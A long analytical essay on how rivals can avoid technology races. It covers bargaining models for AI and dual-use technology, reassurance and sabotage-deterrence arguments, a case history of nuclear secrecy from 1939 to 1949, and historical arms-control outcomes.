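Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, model an agreement in which the laggard promises not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the exchange of civilian nuclear help for restraint. Both sides keep to the bargain because each would lose by breaking it.

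Simply paying the laggard to stay out of the race often would not work. Suppose that winning is worth 100, that the laggard has a 15 per cent chance of winning, and that racing would cost it 2. The laggard expects to gain 13 by racing, and the leader expects to lose 15, so both would be better off if the laggard stayed out in return for payments totalling 14. But the laggard falls further behind once it stops its research. If its chance of winning drops to 5 per cent while the leader still owes most of the money, the leader can expect to lose only 5 from a new race, so it stops paying. A laggard that foresees this will not stop racing.

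Sharing discoveries can solve this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume. If the laggard's chance stays near 15 per cent, the leader still has 15 to lose by breaking the bargain. The leader also gives up little by sharing knowledge, because it still has that knowledge afterwards.

Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. To see how both limits can arise with the same invented numbers, suppose the shared discoveries are worth 20 to the laggard and sharing them reduces the leader's payoff by 10.

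| Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard's gain from racing | Leader's loss from a race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 5 | The leader won't give up 10 to prevent a loss of 5, so they race |
| 15% | 13 | 15 | Both prefer the bargain |
| 40% | 38 | 40 | The laggard won't give up 38 for 20, so they race |

Stafford and Trager's own model unfolds over time and also includes the harm that a race does to both sides. They show that the bargain doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly.

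The result complicates a leader's plan to deny technology first and bargain later. If its controls work too well, the laggard no longer poses enough of a threat to make the leader keep its side of a bargain. But if the leader shares too freely, the laggard may come to prefer racing to bargaining.

The leader must also have something to share that doesn't help with the forbidden research, which is difficult with a dual-use technology. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, in the journal *Orbis*, notes a debate over whether the nuclear bargain has done more harm than good. For AI, knowledge about safety might be easier to trade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that collaboration would make it more likely that whoever first deploys superintelligence knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals its makers intend). But a method that makes a system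 more controllable may also make it more useful as a weapon.

### When a transfer hurts the leader

Even without a race for a particular weapon, a leader may lose by letting a rival become more productive. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models this in two stages. First, the leader decides whether to offer a dual-use technology, and the laggard decides whether to accept it. Then each state divides its resources between arms and consumer goods. If peace holds, each keeps its own goods and the arms are worthless. If conflict breaks out, the two states divide all the goods in proportion to their arms.

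If peace were certain, neither state would arm and the leader would not mind sharing its technology. If conflict is possible, sharing helps the laggard produce more goods, which adds to the total the two states compete for, but it also helps the laggard build more arms. A laggard that is far behind puts everything into arms, because it has more to gain by taking goods than by making them. Any improvement in its technology then goes into arms too, and the leader loses. A laggard that is closer to the leader produces both goods and arms, and the leader gains from its progress.

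With equal resources, the dividing line is at (1 − *σ*)/(3 + *σ*) of the leader's productivity, where *σ* is the probability of peace. This is one-third if conflict is certain and one-seventh if peace and conflict are equally likely. A higher probability of conflict therefore widens the range in which the leader loses from small improvements in the laggard's technology.

A partial transfer can be worse for the leader than either a full one or none. Suppose conflict is certain, the leader's productivity is 1 and the laggard's is 0.2. Camacho and colleagues' formulas then give the leader a payoff of 0.42 without a transfer. If the laggard caught up, the leader would get 0.50, even though total arms would double. If the laggard could only reach a productivity of 0.5, the leader would get 0.375, so it would refuse the transfer. A country can remain backward because its richer rival won't help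 it, which Camacho and colleagues call a "low-technology trap".

If the technology improves only civilian production, the laggard, rather than the leader, might refuse the transfer, according to the 2022 version of *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion*. One possible reason is that the laggard's extra output would give the leader more to fight for. A leader that offers purely civilian technology in return for restraint therefore can't assume that the laggard will want it.

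Camacho and colleagues compare their predictions with cross-border patent filings from 1995 to 2018, using sanctions as a sign of conflict. Transfers from leaders to laggards were less frequent than other transfers when there was conflict, when the technological gap was wider and when the laggard was less able to absorb technology. These results fit the model, but they are indirect evidence of governments' intentions, because firms file patents to protect their sales, and sanctions can reduce those sales whatever a government thinks about arms.

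The model also assumes that the laggard can catch up with the leader but never overtake it, and that a state that loses a conflict loses goods but survives. It therefore excludes the possibility that most worries a leader in a race for a disruptive capability, which is that a rival will overtake and destroy it.

### Laggards that take risks

A laggard may also deploy a technology before it is safe. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model when states do this in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They find that the laggard does not take this risk until it has caught up with the leader if their rivalry is only moderate or if the laggard is not very capable. A capable laggard in a bitter rivalry may take the risk while it is still behind.

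Denial affects both conditions. It makes the laggard less capable, which should reduce the danger, but it may also make the rivalry more bitter. A leader that fails to hold its rival back could therefore face a capable opponent that is more willing to take risks.

The leader can't remove this danger just by being careful itself. *Agreements Have a Clock* tests a rule that caps the risk the leader may take each month while the follower keeps racing. The rule lowers the risk of a catastrophe caused by the leader but raises the global risk, because it slows the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability.

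### Reassuring the laggard

The leader can also try to make rivals less afraid of its victory. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They worry that a rival might attack to stop the United States from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. This is Bas and Coe's commitment problem with the roles reversed, because here the rival doesn't believe the leader's promise.

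Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is more than a concession to adversaries, as some may see it, because the United States would also benefit from avoiding a war. They note that during the Cold War it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when this reduced its ability to win.

A state can make a promise believable by sending a costly signal, an action whose cost conveys the state's intentions or changes its incentives. For example, a country that mobilises troops in a crisis shows that it is willing to make sacrifices to get its way. To signal restraint, the United States could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. This is called tying hands, because the state bears the cost only if it breaks the promise.

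Patell and Guest identify two problems. The first is the power shift, since a penalty that matters to a state today may be trivial once it has overwhelming power. If an aggressive government valued dominance at 1,000 and would lose 100 by breaking a promise, it would make the promise, wait until it was dominant and then break it. Its rivals could not tell it from a peaceful government. American voters might not punish a broken promise that benefited the country, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it.

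The other problem is a type shift, a change in what the state wants. Rivals may believe that today's leaders mean well but expect them to change as they near dominance, or their successors to be more aggressive. A larger penalty can help with the shift in power, but a signal of present intentions cannot guarantee future ones.

Patell and Guest therefore also consider foreclosure guarantees, actions after which the United States would find it difficult or impossible to threaten its rivals' survival. Such a guarantee works even if intentions change, because it removes the option. They discuss measures such as writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide AI models' behaviour, and using hardware mechanisms to prevent AI systems with certain capabilities. A specification is a weak guarantee by itself, since a government could have it rewritten in secret. Patell and Guest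 class some other ideas, such as automatic degradation, as speculative, partly because they depend on technology that does not yet exist.

They concede that such measures would probably not fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But real governments are less sure. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then destroy the rival's independence. The overall risk is 10 per cent. If reassurance cut the 40 per cent to 20, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war. Reassurance also needn't last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

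This is the most persuasive part of their case because it requires only that signals shift a rival's beliefs, not settle them. But it gives no way to tell how much reassurance is enough, and a government may also have to reassure rivals about private firms. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers linked Google DeepMind's capabilities to the power of the American state.

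### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) argue that if one state came close to dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects by cyber attack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Fear of sabotage would then deter every state from seeking dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

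According to Patell and Guest, several analysts doubt that AI would bring dominance. They argue that a state could not gain a decisive advantage unless it reduced the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, which would require meeting a series of demanding technical conditions. If rivals kept their ability to retaliate, they would have less reason to risk a war through sabotage. Experts also disagree about how likely preventive conflict is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Even if AI would not bring dominance, a rival government that mistakenly feared it would could still attack.

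Bas and Coe's model points to a different weakness, the attacker's need for a clear view of its rival's progress. The attacker would prefer to wait until the danger was close, and a rival that hides its work may succeed before anyone acts, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. The model leaves out limited attacks, but Bas and Coe argue that states would launch them for the same reasons as full wars. A limited attack would presumably be less destructive, though the attacker might have to repeat it.

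The threat of sabotage gives every leading state a reason to hide and protect its projects, which weakens the monitoring that the threat relies on. A state that is making slow progress has the opposite incentive, since letting rivals verify this could prevent an attack. But it will open its laboratories only if it believes rivals won't use what they learn to choose targets. Deterrence by sabotage therefore also requires a credible promise to leave alone any state that stays below the forbidden level.

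## Uranium research, 1939 to 1949: a case history

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. Using that energy would require each fission to free new neutrons as well, and nobody yet knew whether it did. If it freed enough of them, they could split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which might run steadily in a power plant or all at once in a bomb.

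Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from the participants' papers. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, with reason. Szilard's patent on the chain reaction assumed a nuclear process that no experiment had found, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted in 2014. Szilard complained that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late, the dilemma that Collingridge would describe 45 years later.

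### The proposed silence of 1939

Szilard learned of fission in January 1939 in New York and asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep related work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put it at 10 per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if you may die of it. Both Fermi and Szilard thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by assuming the danger was real.

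On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot, who in 1937 had offered him the use of his Paris laboratory for an experiment. Szilard explained that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing. But he described the letter as a precaution and promised to send a cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He said he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was working on fission, and he didn't mention secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot and his collaborators, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea of withholding results. In mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

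The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for secrecy, and Fermi, though he disagreed, asked the journal to hold the papers. On 31 March another refugee physicist, Victor Weisskopf, cabled a detailed scheme to Paris. Authors would submit papers as usual to establish who had been first, but journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, which left the French as the main party yet to agree.

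Joliot refused in early April. In a letter of 19 April, he told Szilard that he accepted the principle, and that he had refused only because an agreement would have to cover every laboratory likely to take up the question and because the press was already explaining what fission could do. According to Weart, his collaborators later remembered other reasons. They had feared that others would publish first, which would make it harder to raise money for nuclear power, and they had not expected everyone to honour a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of Columbia. Their fuller account is easier to believe, since a scientist has little reason to tell a competitor that he fears losing to him. An American news release had also misled them by wrongly crediting a Washington laboratory with the discovery.

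Most of these physicists seem to have been in something like a trust dilemma, willing to keep quiet if the others did. Their beliefs about the others were often wrong. The French thought that scientists everywhere were working hard on fission neutrons, but Weart finds that only the Columbia group was then doing a similar experiment. At Columbia the decision fell to George Pegram, the head of the physics department. By Szilard's account, Pegram chose publication partly because Rabi had discovered that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the results. Rabi took this as a sign of a leak, but Szilard had told Goldhaber the results himself and brought him into the pact by swearing him to secrecy.

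Szilard had wanted Columbia to keep silent even without the French. He argued that Joliot would eventually have to agree to secrecy, because Columbia would be reading French results without sharing its own. Nobody tested this. Doing so would have required Fermi to give up credit for his work indefinitely in the hope that Joliot would change his mind.

On 22 April *Nature* published a second French paper, which estimated that each fission frees between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly warned their governments, and Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Withholding the paper could therefore have delayed the start of the German programme, though a late start did not cause Germany's later difficulties. The delay would probably have been short, because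 the discovery of fission was already public and a German group could have repeated the French measurement.

### The censorship committee of 1940

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. In February 1940, Szilard completed a paper showing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it. Through Albert Einstein, he warned the White House that the paper would appear unless the government asked him to withhold it and took some action of its own. The threat led to a meeting in April, where an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

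That spring Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and carbon in the form of graphite was the cheap candidate. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but Pegram took Szilard's side and Fermi complied. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which does not sustain a chain reaction. Turner reasoned that in a reactor it would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. That element is plutonium, which can be separated from uranium chemically. This is far easier than separating uranium-235, the rare form that a uranium bomb needs, from uranium-238. Turner held the paper back at Szilard's request.

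In mid-June, however, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley that reported the first step of Turner's process. They had not connected their work with fission. The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who was already organising a system of review. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of 1945, dates Breit's proposal to an April meeting of the National Research Council, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Journal editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who circulated them to a subcommittee of six that included Pegram and the physicist Eugene Wigner, and then told the editors whether to publish. Taking part was voluntary. Smyth calls the system very successful, but notes that war work soon left physicists with few papers to submit.

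Breit succeeded within weeks where Szilard had failed a year earlier. The fall of France had changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed such a procedure six months before. Breit also needed fewer people to agree, since nearly every important American physics paper went through a few editors and he did not have to persuade anyone abroad. He was a member of the National Academy of Sciences writing on behalf of a committee, while Szilard had been a refugee without a post. Breit also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Szilard had seen the need to compensate authors too, and had suggested paying young physicists extra for the publications they gave up.

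Secrecy also slowed the Americans. In 1940 Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the government's uranium committee, at first wanted to exclude Szilard and Fermi from a meeting about their own work because the subject was secret. Wellerstein says that in 1941 Briggs failed to pass on a British report which concluded that the United States could build a bomb, and a British visitor had to come and find out what had happened to it. Wellerstein regards that report, rather than Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, as the beginning of the American bomb programme.

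### Turner's paper and the graphite measurement

Holding back Turner's paper achieved little against Germany. Weart thinks the paper could have given the Germans an essential clue, but the letter by McMillan and Abelson gave them most of that clue less than three weeks after Turner wrote to Szilard. According to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), German scientists learned from the letter that uranium in a reactor would produce a long-lived element 94. Any physicist who knew the published theory of fission could infer that this element would probably be usable in a bomb. McMillan and Abelson hadn't meant to reveal anything, and a system that relies on authors to withhold their own dangerous results fails when they don't recognise the danger.

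Withholding the graphite result is the campaign's best-known supposed success. According to Weart, German experimenters wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they gave up graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. He suggests that the course of the war might conceivably have been different if Fermi's figure for carbon's absorption had been published.

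Park, Herzele and Koeth reread the German reports and dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024). Physicists express a nucleus's tendency to absorb neutrons as an area, here in millibarns, and a moderator needs a low value. In his reports of 1939 and 1940, Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, had predicted 3.0 millibarns for carbon, the same value Fermi measured in April 1940. Another German physicist calculated that a reactor could work with anything up to 7.8. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested Siemens graphite, the purest that German industry made in quantity, and got 9.2. To find out how much of this came from impurities, they burned a sample and measured the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. That left 7.5 for carbon itself, so close to the limit that Bothe judged carbon unsuitable.

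The error arose because most of the boron, a strong neutron absorber, had escaped during burning. Fermi encountered the same puzzle with American graphite within two weeks of Bothe. In April 1941 Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron in the Siemens graphite, but Bothe apparently never heard of his result directly. The German army sent reports only to those it thought needed them, so secrecy may have somewhat hindered the Germans here too.

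Park and colleagues also recalculated the wartime figures, because both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons.

| Material | Absorption as measured (millibarns) | Absorption, corrected | Impurities, as parts per million of boron (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, Germany | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGS/AGX graphite, United States | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer graphite, United States | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
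| AGOT graphite, United States | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

The last two American grades came from an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, and AGOT went into the first working reactor in December 1942. Germany had nothing comparable. Its imports of American petroleum coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of every kind of coke. When the German army reviewed the programme in February 1942, it knew that boron had partly caused Bothe's result but considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

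This is strong evidence against the idea that one hidden number misled the Germans. Publication might still have helped them somewhat, by giving Bothe reason to blame impurities at once and others reason to look for better coke while there was time. Popp and colleagues go further than Park and colleagues and call Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", although he had used the wrong scattering value. They also date the army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, eight months before the experiment they say it was based on. If that date is right, the choice can't have depended on Bothe's result, and other reasons they give, such as Germany's control of the Norwegian heavy-water plant, become more important.

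The withheld figure may have mattered more to the Soviet Union. Weart notes that Soviet physicists at first did not take carbon seriously as a moderator. They changed their view in 1943 because of intelligence reports, and their first reactor, which started up in December 1946, used graphite.

### Flerov and the missing papers

Early in 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited the university library in Voronezh. Two years earlier he and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and he wanted to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and the leading American physicists, who had been publishing on fission constantly, had stopped. Flerov concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

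The letter's influence is uncertain. Spies had been sending Moscow information about the British project since the autumn of 1941, and the order to resume Soviet uranium research came only in September 1942. Flerov's inference was also less secure than it looks in hindsight, because American physicists would have published less anyway once they went to work on radar and other weapons. But the inference was correct, and he made it using only a library. Szilard had made the same inference about Germany. In April 1940 he told Joliot that the Germans were reportedly preventing publications on uranium and working in secret, and gave this as a reason to stop publishing too.

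Breit's committee did let some harmless papers through, and letting more through might have made the gap less obvious. But it could hardly have hidden that a whole group of well-known people had stopped publishing on uranium.

### A race against a reduced programme

A country may be able to infer from a rival's silence that the rival has started a programme, but not whether it has since cut the programme back. After a review in February 1942, the German army decided that uranium research would not help to win the war soon enough and handed it to civilian authorities. That August, the United States formally established the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb. Popp and colleagues put the German programme's wartime budget at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion dollars for the Manhattan Project. Even counting a mark as equal to a dollar, as they do to allow for the smaller German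 economy, the Americans spent 200 times as much.

Popp and colleagues argue that Germany's bomb programme cannot be said to have failed, because it "was never started". They think that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible by 1944, but only if a determined effort had begun by about the middle of 1940. No German physicist worked out how a bomb would function the way Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did in Britain in a few days that spring. The historian Mark Walker thinks that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "try" means. He holds that the German state never made the industrial effort a bomb required, but that its scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reject his claim about the scientists, pointing out that the army neglected cyclotrons, the machines needed to make the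 first traces of plutonium, and that German physicists kept two captured ones away from the programme. Both sides agree that there was no large German bomb project for the Americans to beat.

If Roosevelt's advisers had known this in 1942, they might have given the bomb less priority, and it might not have been ready by August 1945. But they would have had trouble believing it. A reduced programme can grow again, and Germany still controlled the heavy-water plant in Norway, which Allied commandos sabotaged in February 1943. Good information did arrive in November 1944, when Alsos, the American mission that searched for German nuclear work, captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. The Manhattan Project did not slow down, and only one of its scientists, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. By then the factories existed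 and the war with Japan was still going on. Better information about a rival is therefore most likely to prevent a race if it comes before large spending begins.

American secrecy apparently hid the size of the Manhattan Project from German intelligence, and this may have kept Germany from trying harder. But if Popp and colleagues are right about the deadline of 1940, a German effort provoked by news of the project would have come too late to produce a weapon.

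### Secrecy by law: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The physicists had expected their silence to end with the war, but in 1946 Congress made it permanent. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how that year's Atomic Energy Act created a new legal category, "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material for power, unless the government had declared the information open. This made knowledge about weapons "born secret", and the penalties for misusing it included death. Congress didn't specify in the Act whether this also applied to people who worked something out for themselves.

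Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, had already raised that question. In the autumn of 1945 they set out to work out its design from pre-war papers and from Smyth's history, which the government had published three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. They wrote a textbook to show that secrecy was futile. One chapter explained that a bomb-maker could set off a core by squeezing it with a symmetrical implosion. This was the principle of the Nagasaki bomb, and officials treated even the word "implosion" as taboo.

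The censors could not order particular passages deleted without confirming that those passages were correct. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was designed, advised the War Department to say only that the book described none of the project's work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that the section on bomb design be removed, and the authors agreed. By then they had sent out 30 or 40 copies of the original.

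The episode doesn't quite prove what the nine physicists wanted it to. An officer who had worked on the bomb suspected that they had picked up hints from former Los Alamos staff. More importantly, achieving implosion is much harder than knowing it is possible. The explosive charges must go off within about a millionth of a second of each other, and Los Alamos employed some 2,500 people at its peak. Keeping the engineering secret therefore protected much more than keeping the principle secret.

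The Act also applied to allies. It ended most of Britain's wartime nuclear cooperation with the United States, and in January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb independently. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. The ministers had other reasons, including prestige and doubt about American protection, but the loss of American cooperation had removed their main reason to rely on a shared programme.

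### International ownership: the Acheson-Lilienthal report

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, told President Truman in September 1945 that he had to choose between a secret arms race and international collaboration. Grace's interview with Wellerstein reproduces part of his memorandum. Bush argued that an open exchange of science would give away very little. He expected that if both sides kept secrets and spied, the Soviet Union would learn more than America would, and he thought the United States could not hide basic science from the Russians without hiding it from most American scientists. Some objected that sharing meant giving up the gun on America's hip during difficult negotiations. Bush replied that the gun had no powder in it, since the United States could not draw it.

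In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, published a plan for international control. It was drawn up by a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, with Robert Oppenheimer as its main technical expert. The consultants concluded that forbidding bombs and sending inspectors would not work if each country ran its own nuclear industry.

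The consultants reasoned that making fuel for power and making material for bombs share most of their steps. If states may own mines, enrichment plants and reactors, the existence of one is not a violation, so an inspector has to prove what its owners intend or show that some material is missing. For that he must understand the plant as well as the people who run it do, and the consultants doubted that able scientists would spend their careers inspecting plants while the interesting research went on elsewhere. They also expected national rivalry to continue, because each state would want the plants that would help it most if the agreement broke down.

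The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to running reactors, and leave only safe ones, such as medical research, to states. A private or national plant doing dangerous work would then be a violation in itself, which anyone could recognise without judging motives. The Authority would do its own research to keep its staff at the front of the field. It would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if a state seized those on its territory, the others would be warned and would have plants of their own to turn to. International ownership would therefore shorten detection time and lengthen breakout time.

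This is a good argument against inspecting a large civilian industry that resembles a weapons programme. It is weaker where states are willing to do without that industry, because inspectors then have little legal activity to sort through. The later nuclear regime combined national ownership with international inspectors, the approach the consultants had rejected. The plan also relied on the hope that operators could "denature" nuclear fuel by adding material that would make it hard to use in bombs, an idea that physicists soon qualified.

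### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority but added guaranteed punishment for violators, and he insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto that punishment. Control would come into force in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate system was working, and until then it would keep its weapons and the knowledge of how to make them.

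Five days after Baruch spoke on 14 June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. Each government would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would remain. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

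One explanation for the failure is the American terms. The plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs, and to trust an authority in which America's friends would have a majority. Acheson thought the clause on the veto unnecessary, because punishing a great power would mean war whatever the rules were. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the negotiations. Truman wrote to Baruch that America should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others could not arm, the argument Bush had tried to answer.

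Another explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and his spies had already sent him the design. Gromyko's proposal would have disarmed the United States without any outside check on Soviet laboratories. On this view, Stalin would have refused better American terms too, though the refusal would have been more embarrassing.

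The second explanation has more evidence, since the Soviet programme began before the negotiations and did not slow during them, but the two are compatible. Neither government would take the first step, because it would then have depended on a promise that the other could easily break. A research-stage agreement would have avoided part of this problem, because there would have been no existing bombs to argue about. By 1946 the United States had passed that stage, and the Soviet Union knew exactly what it lacked. The United States did not use its monopoly to force the matter by war, and Bas and Coe disagree with most historians about why.

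### Espionage and the Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. It was nearly a copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, whose design the physicist Klaus Fuchs had described in detail to Soviet intelligence by June 1945. Groves made the Pennsylvania physicists remove their paragraph on implosion in 1946, which kept the idea from others but not from the Soviet government, the one he was most worried about. Wellerstein notes that the United States declassified implosion only in 1951, so that prosecutors could use it in the spy trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

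By common estimates, espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. If so, perfect secrecy would have delayed the first Soviet test only until 1950 or 1951. A shortage of uranium seems to have held the Soviet programme back at least as much as a lack of knowledge did. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the known supplies of ore, and the programme was short of uranium for years. Soviet physicists later recalled that about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds seized in Germany in 1945 had saved them roughly a year. Germany's difficulty with graphite was similar, in that it also lacked a material more than an idea. In both cases, however, governments found other sources or could have looked for them, so the shortages only caused delay.

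All these figures for delay are guesses about a history that didn't happen. The case shows that scientists can censor themselves, that a reader can notice their silence, and that a country can race against a programme that has shrunk, but one case is not enough to estimate how often these things will happen. The secrecy, the war and the shortage of materials also came at the same time, and the record gives no way to separate their effects. The case is unusual, too, because a few dozen people in a handful of laboratories did most of the early work, and because building a bomb required factories the size of towns.

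An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the news in September 1949. Four months later, after a secret debate among his advisers, he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

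## Comparisons of past attempts to limit new weapons

One case history cannot show how often early control works. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), an earlier and longer study by the two analysts who doubted that anyone could "bottle up" AI, compares many attempts to limit weapons and examines why some succeed. Its examples range from ancient Indian law codes that forbade poisoned arrows to the 2008 convention against cluster munitions (bombs that scatter many smaller ones).

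### How the cases came out

Scharre and Lamberth call an attempt successful if it restrained what states did, whether in developing, building, deploying or using a weapon. It need not involve a treaty. In the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers who carried it. Compliance need not be perfect either, and many of their verdicts are phrases such as "generally successful, with some exceptions". Grouping similar verdicts gives these totals for their 44 entries:

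| Verdict | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 16 | Expanding bullets, nuclear weapons on the seabed, blinding lasers |
| Largely successful | 8 | Biological weapons, chemical weapons, the 1997 land-mine ban |
| Partly successful | 5 | Missile exports, incendiary weapons |
| Short-lived, or collapsed later | 6 | Size of navies, missile defences |
| Failed | 6 | Crossbows, gas projectiles, submarine warfare |
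| Unknown | 3 | Ancient Indian bans |

Of the 41 attempts with a known outcome, 24 (59 per cent) succeeded wholly or largely. Scharre and Lamberth stress that states usually compete without any limits, and the table leaves out weapons that nobody tried to limit, so 59 per cent is not the chance that states will control a new weapon. The table also counts some agreements more than once. The Outer Space Treaty, for instance, counts as one success for orbit and another for the moon.

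Some of the table's verdicts are generous. It lists the ban on cluster munitions as generally successful, although Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia have used these weapons since 2008 and the United States, Russia and China never joined. It rates the rules on incendiary weapons a "mixed success", while the text calls the same rules, together with those on land mines, "a miserable failure". Restraint also does not prove that an agreement caused it, since some states may never have wanted the weapon.

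### Desirability and feasibility

Scharre and Lamberth explain the outcomes with two conditions. The first is that a limit has to be desirable, which depends on the weapon's military value and its "perceived horribleness", meaning cruel injuries, harm to civilians and danger to political stability. Military value counts for more. Most states have given up poison gas, but the nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons, which are more horrible.

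Gas does have some military value, however. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* points out that the threat of it alone forces enemy troops to fight in masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. Most states gave gas up because this advantage seemed small compared with the suffering it caused and the likelihood that an enemy would retaliate with gas.

The limit also has to be feasible. States must be able to agree on a clear line, keep to it, and check whether others do. It helps if few states need to agree. The rules for submarines failed because commanders could not follow them safely. Maritime law required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and provide for the crew's safety before sinking it. The submarine had to surface to do this, which left it so vulnerable that the merchant ship could ram it. Germany tried to follow the rules early in both world wars and gave up each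 time.

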